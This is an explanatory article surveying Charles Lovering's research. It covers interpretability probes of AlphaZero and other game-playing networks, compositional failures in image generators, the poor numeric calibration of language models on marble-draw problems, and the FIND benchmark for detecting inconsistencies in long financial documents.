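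Lovering and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero first learns which cells touch and then builds concepts from that, by comparing the network's internal representations of the cells. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar representations were nearly always neighbors. This similarity started to improve only after the results of the behavioral tests did, which rules out a strict sequence of learning the board first and concepts second.

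Negative concepts gave the weakest results. At the end of training, AlphaZero still played pointless moves in about 25% of the relevant tests, probably because its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. In one game the researchers examined by hand, it preferred a move that prolonged the game to one that won at once, because it valued both above 0.98. So an agent could recognize a dead cell and still fill it. Failing these tests is poor evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concept, because they measure whether it acts on the concept when doing so doesn't affect whether it wins.

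### The same question in chess

A team at DeepMind and Google Brain was doing similar work on chess at the same time. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed for concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. Using positions from human games, they trained a separate probe for every concept at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

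Many concepts, some surprisingly complex, started to become readable around step 32,000 of a million. From the tenth layer on, a probe could account for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen.

On his website, Lovering describes the chess results as consistent with those in Hex, with short-term concepts in higher layers than long-term ones. One concept that fits this pattern well is whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which became steadily easier to read from layer to layer. But Stockfish's general measure of threats and its count of material were easiest to read in early layers and then became much harder to read. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the network uses these quantities in intermediate calculations and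 then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form. In chess, the layer where a concept is easiest to read seems to depend on more than how soon the concept matters.

McGrath and colleagues say their probes show correlation, not causation. They note that the Hex study went further by examining the use of concepts as well as their representation. Still, Lovering and his coauthors never edited the network's internal representation of a bridge to see whether AlphaZero would stop defending bridges. The agent might represent bridges in one place and defend them by some other means, roughly as the image encoders seemed to do with "horizontal".

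McGrath's group later looked for concepts that people don't already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and had four leading grandmasters study positions that illustrated them.

### Later studies that edit concepts

Researchers have since run the missing kind of test on other game-playing networks. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the whole board from its activations. When researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

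The early Othello probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports a reason to doubt this. Probes on the middle layers got only about 2% of squares wrong, but the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. Later work found that linear probes were enough if they labeled each piece "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

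The work closest to the Hex study is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It examined an agent with no built-in search that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear probes recovered two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets, which the agent revised when a route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could edit these representations to make the agent form and carry out a different plan.

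These results make it less likely that the failures in Lovering and Pavlick's causal test reflect a general limit of networks. They also suggest two changes to the method. The Othello and Sokoban researchers edited activations inside the network, where the edits could affect later computation, and in Othello they replaced one value with another instead of erasing the concept. The image encoders might still fail such a test, since a game's exact rules may lead a network to represent the board equally exactly.

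Two papers from 2026 refine the method. *MetaOthello* compares how networks represent different versions of Othello. A probe for one version could edit the board of another about as accurately as that version's own probe, even though the two probes were only moderately similar. Similarity between representations is therefore a poor guide to whether they function the same way. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* treats a board as a set of square-color pairs and edits it by swapping one pair. This is closer to Fodor's idea of structured thoughts than Lovering and Pavlick's classes, which are plain combinations such as "oval and horizontal".

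### A horse riding an astronaut

Lovering and Pavlick acknowledged that their image classes left out any structure in which order matters. "Oval and horizontal" means the same as "horizontal and oval", but a horse riding an astronaut is different from an astronaut riding a horse. Image generators in 2023 could often draw an astronaut riding a horse but not the reverse. Critics took this as a sign that the generators copy familiar scenes rather than combine concepts.

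Lovering and Pavlick tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 2.1, because its training data were public. They searched about 1.3 billion captions with a grammar-parsing program and counted combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". They then wrote prompts for 769 combinations that someone could draw, generated one image for each, and had five people rate how well it matched. Ratings ran from 0 to 1. A regression estimated how the rating changed with each tenfold increase in a count, while controlling for how often the individual words appeared in each role:

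| Prompts | Effect of the prompt's own count | Effect of the reversed count | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed version absent from training | +0.31 | – | 0.56 |
| Prompt itself absent from training | – | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Both present, prompt is the commoner order | +0.25 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both present, prompt is the rarer order | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) | 0.46 |

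Prompts that appeared more often did better. Among prompts whose reversed version never appeared, the number of appearances correlated with the rating at 0.421, and 18 of the 26 prompts with over 100 appearances succeeded.

The evidence that a scene is harder to generate when its reverse is common is much less clear. The effect was large only when the prompt already followed the more common order. For prompts that reversed the usual order, like "horse riding astronaut", it was small and not significant. The paper's abstract uses the horse and astronaut to illustrate the effect, but in the body Lovering and Pavlick write that they found no strong evidence for it in such cases. Whether a word usually appeared as a subject or an object explained more. When the prompt was absent from training, ratings were lower if its subject usually appeared as an object. "A ball chasing a dog" may fail mainly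 because captions rarely describe a ball acting on something else.

The two conclude that the model uses some form of "mix-and-match" rather than abstract rules for combining parts, though they call the results "not definitive". The model drew some rare combinations well, which they suggest may be because it had seen similar, common ones. For example, a model trained on many images of dogs biting bones might be able to draw a hound chewing a stick. The counts are also rough, because the parser found a combination in only about 10% of captions, and when they checked 100 of those by hand, 36 should not have been parsed. They also observed the training data without changing it, so some other factor could make a scene both common and easy to draw.

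In a later note on the web version of Lovering and Pavlick's paper, Lovering writes that reinforcement learning methods with direct feedback on this kind of error have "apparently helped" image generators generalize, though he gives no figures. He expects the underlying problems to persist, perhaps in "more muted and non-obvious ways", because he doesn't think anyone has found a systematic fix.

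## Evaluating language models at Kensho

On his homepage, Lovering says he focused on interpretability during his doctorate and focuses on evaluation at Kensho. Evaluation suits the models he now tests, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI keeps that model's inner workings private, so outside researchers can't train probes on its activations as they did with BERT. They can only study how it responds to the inputs they choose.

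Kensho also has a commercial interest in how models behave. Its owner, S&P Global, sells credit ratings, benchmarks and data. S&P Global completed its purchase of Kensho on April 9, 2018 (S&P Global, 2018), for about $550 million, according to Goodwin (2018), the law firm that advised Kensho. S&P Global describes Kensho as its hub for AI and the source of technology behind many of its products (*Kensho*, a page for investors). Kensho's chief executive, Bhavesh Dayalji, is also S&P Global's chief AI officer. Kensho lists how well language models use numbers among its research topics, and Lovering's calibration study is on the same subject.

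### Ninety-eight blue marbles and ninety-nine red

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. After "the Eiffel Tower is in", nearly all the probability should go to "Paris". After a sentence about a fair coin flip, it should be split evenly between heads and tails. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the numbers in the text. They presented the paper in 2025 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

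In their main example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of red should be 99/197, or about 50.3%, but GPT-4o assigned it 99.7%.

One answer like this could be a quirk of the wording, so they generated 165,000 problems about colors, with many pairs of colors and numbers in both orders. They added 33,600 word problems about other things, such as which species of tree lightning struck, and 4,500 that asked for a number picked at random from a range. They tested eight open models and four from OpenAI. The open models came in base versions, which had only been pre-trained, and instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow requests. The prompts for the tuned models explicitly asked for calibrated probabilities.

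They scored each answer by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move to turn the model's distribution into the ideal one. Suppose a bag has 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, so the ideal is 34% purple and 66% white. Putting all the probability on white misplaces 34 percentage points and scores 0.48, while putting it all on purple misplaces 66 points and scores 0.93. With two options, the score is about 1.4 times the misplaced share, so GPT-4o's answer about the red marbles would score about 0.70.

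In *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, a write-up on his website, Lovering (2025) gives average scores on the color problems for six models and several simple strategies. The table adds one more strategy from the paper, the 70% rule:

| Model or strategy | Average distance from ideal (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always put 70% on the likelier option | 0.15 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 |
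| GPT-4o | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |
| Always put 100% on the likelier option | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.48 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 |
| Always put 100% on the first option, or on the second | 0.71 |
| Always put 100% on the less likely option | 0.95 |

(The paper gives GPT-4o mini 0.40 instead of 0.42, which doesn't change the comparison.)

No model did better than random probabilities, and only three of the six did better than always betting everything on the likelier color. The models lost to random probabilities largely because they were overconfident, though many of them often favored the likelier color. Lovering and colleagues generated the random probabilities by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1 and converting them with a formula that, for such numbers, never gives either color more than about 73%. When they changed the formula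 so that nearly all the probability went to one color, the random strategy's score worsened to 0.71.

On the word problems, none of the 12 models beat the strategy of always choosing the more likely option. Rewriting the color problems with 500 new templates made only a small difference to the scores of the three models retested, two of which did slightly worse.

It is debatable whether a model should split its probability this way. Someone who wants a single best guess is better off hearing "red" every time. Lovering and colleagues present calibration as a normative assumption and accept that a single answer can't do much harm. They are concerned about repeated use. If a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model always recommends the same one, perhaps because of its name, the others lose customers for no good reason.

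People aren't good at being random either. In a side experiment, ten volunteers and three OpenAI models played 100 rounds of a game of choosing heads or tails unpredictably, while a simple program tried to guess each choice from the earlier ones. Random play wins half the time. People won 33% of rounds and GPT-4o won 36%. Only 7% of the human sequences passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 19% to 43% for the models.

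### The order of the colors

The errors followed patterns unrelated to how many marbles there were of each color. When purple came before white in the prompt, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, although white was the more common color in half of them. When white came first, it chose the more common color in 99 of 100. Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose the second option. Two models from the same developer often had similar color preferences, which led Lovering and colleagues to suspect that the preferences came from the training data.

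They also checked how often each number appears in a public collection of text, since the developers of these models don't publish their training data. A larger gap in frequency between the two numbers was associated with worse calibration on the color problems for base models (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71), but with better calibration for OpenAI's models. As in Lovering's earlier study of image captions, these are only correlations, and here the public text is only a guess at the training data.

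Base models often continued the sentence with a word that wasn't one of the two colors, and instruction tuning reduced this problem. Llama 3.1 8B put 38% of its probability on the colors before tuning and 80% after, and its average distance fell from 0.55 to 0.40. But tuned models concentrated too much of their probability on one option, a problem known as mode collapse. Mode collapse was clearest when the task was to pick a number from a range. Averaged over the eight open models, the most likely number got 28% of the probability before tuning and 66% after, compared with an ideal of 23%.

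All eight models scored worse on the number ranges after tuning. The base models scored between 0.13 and 0.21, and the tuned ones between 0.22 and 0.71. Lovering and colleagues attribute part of the base models' advantage to low probability on the valid options, but this doesn't fit their figures well, because the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. Only the tuned models received the prompts about calibration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

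### The rerun on newer models

Lovering later gave 10,000 new color problems to each of several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. None was well calibrated, and GPT-4o still had the lowest average error. GPT-5.2 always picked the more likely color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always picked the first color listed. Individual results changed between runs even when he fixed the random seed, but each model's overall pattern was fairly stable.

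GPT-5.2 was a partial improvement because it never favored the wrong color. It still showed mode collapse, since it gave the same answer whether a bag had one extra red marble or 90.

The rerun didn't test the models with reasoning turned on, which is how people often use them. OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities for many of its newer models, and provides them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when the user sets reasoning effort to "none". A model that reasons first could work out that the answer is 99/197, but it would still have to choose a color with that probability. Researchers could test whether it does by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

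### A second meaning of calibration

Researchers often use "calibration" in another sense, to mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, that base models do well by this standard. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with accuracy on four datasets, for models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

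Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its training error, and pre-training should find such an easy improvement. But the model can make this correction only if it can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to reach each answer. It usually can't when it reasons step by step, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning broke the calibration, as did instruction tuning.

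The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A model's uncertainty about a capital city comes from missing knowledge, while the marble problem supplies all the relevant information and the uncertainty comes from the random draw. Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose half the bags in a test are mostly red and half are mostly blue, in matching proportions. A model that gives red a 50% probability every time is calibrated on average, since red comes up in half of the draws, even though its answer doesn't depend on the numbers given for each bag.

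The studies partly agree on instruction tuning, as both found that tuned models have worse probabilities in some respect. The base models' good scores on number ranges also fit Nakkiran's results. Those results conflict with the broader claim that language models' probabilities are never calibrated, which the title of Lovering's paper might suggest without its last three words.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, use "calibration" in nearly the same sense as Lovering. They fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given center and width. They compared training on the correct probability of each possible next token with training on many numbers drawn from the distribution. The two methods worked about equally well with the same amount of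 training.

The models then improved on 12 kinds of distribution that had not been in their training, including a weighted coin flip. Their error, again measured by Wasserstein distance, fell by a median factor of two to four. When asked in ordinary language to name a random city or animal, the models also spread their probability over far more possible answers. However, some models got worse at arithmetic after the training.

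This supports Lovering's finding that models are poor at spreading probability without special training, but it also suggests that the failure is not a fixed limit. His own data suggested the same, since models occasionally came within 0.05 of the ideal. The marble problem also requires a model to infer the distribution from the contents of the bag. That step remains untested, because Baldelli and colleagues named the distribution in the prompt.

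Lovering mentions another possible remedy, verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several answers and states a probability for each. He also notes some evidence that biases in short choices don't necessarily carry over to longer pieces of writing.

### Finding errors in long documents

Lovering's next study as lead author used a task closer to S&P Global's business. Financial experts check reports for statements that contradict each other, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. Experts told the researchers that checking the tables in one such document took about four hours on average. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues built a benchmark called FIND to measure how well language models do this work (*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, 2026).

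FIND has 500 documents, 375 for testing and 125 for development. They include company filings, bond disclosures, government labor statistics and non-fiction books. Half are longer than about 35,000 tokens, or roughly 60 pages. Financial experts inserted an error into every document, which took about two hours each, including review. In one document, the text gives a town's certified "free cash" as $32,813,163, but a table gives it as $38,813,163.

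Each model had to list every inconsistency it could find, quote the conflicting passages and explain the problem. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the list included the inserted error. Its judgments almost perfectly matched those of humans on a sample of 200 responses.

GPT-5, released in 2025, found 64% of the inserted errors, the most of the 11 models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. GPT-5 found 87% of the errors in the short labor reports but only 43% in the bond disclosures, the longest documents. It found 54% of structural errors, such as a reference to the wrong table, and 68% of wrong numbers. All 11 models missed the inserted error in 78 of the test documents.

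Newer models do better on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scores 76%, and even the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 67%, according to Kensho's 2026 post *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*

The models also reported errors that nobody had inserted. The researchers at first took these for failures, then found that many were real mistakes in the published originals. Experts judged 52.5% of GPT-5's additional suggestions on a sample of documents to be genuine inconsistencies. The financial experts initially agreed on only 58.8% of the suggestions and settled the rest by discussion. For 50 research papers, two of the study's authors graded the suggestions and judged 136 of 196 (69%) to be genuine, though none of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

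Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found mistakes, mostly wrong sums in long tables. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these mistakes. GPT-5 found the error in 12 of 25 research papers that their authors had later corrected. The headline score of 64% is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a model would catch in a real audit of large tables.

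The benchmark has other limits. All its documents are in English, the inserted errors tend to come early in the text, and none involves a chart or image. It doesn't test whether a model can fix an error, which often requires information from outside the document. If two figures disagree, for example, the document alone may not show which is right.

### Other papers, and advice on using models

The three finance papers on Lovering's ACL Anthology page also present benchmarks. *BizBench* (Krumdick, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) sets eight tasks that involve reading financial documents and writing programs to calculate answers, and reports that models were held back mainly by a limited understanding of business and finance. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) pairs 7,437 existing questions with full documents instead of short excerpts, which raises the average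 length from under 700 words to 123,000. Both are part of Kensho's *S&P AI Benchmarks*, a public set of tests. The third, *SEC-QA*, is a 2025 workshop paper on evaluating answers to financial questions.

A separate publication list, *Charles Lovering*, credits him as an author of *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper on the limits of using one language model to grade another without human-checked answers. FIND partly avoids that problem because its automated judge compares each response with the error the expert inserted.

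Lovering recommends caution when using language models to make decisions that depend on probabilities, because their skill at coding and reasoning hasn't brought the ability to assign probabilities in the right proportions. He and his colleagues consider models already useful for checking documents, partly because a suggested error is often easy to verify, but warn that people who rely on them too much could end up with worse documents. His homepage and Kensho profile don't include his views on AI risk, alignment or governance.
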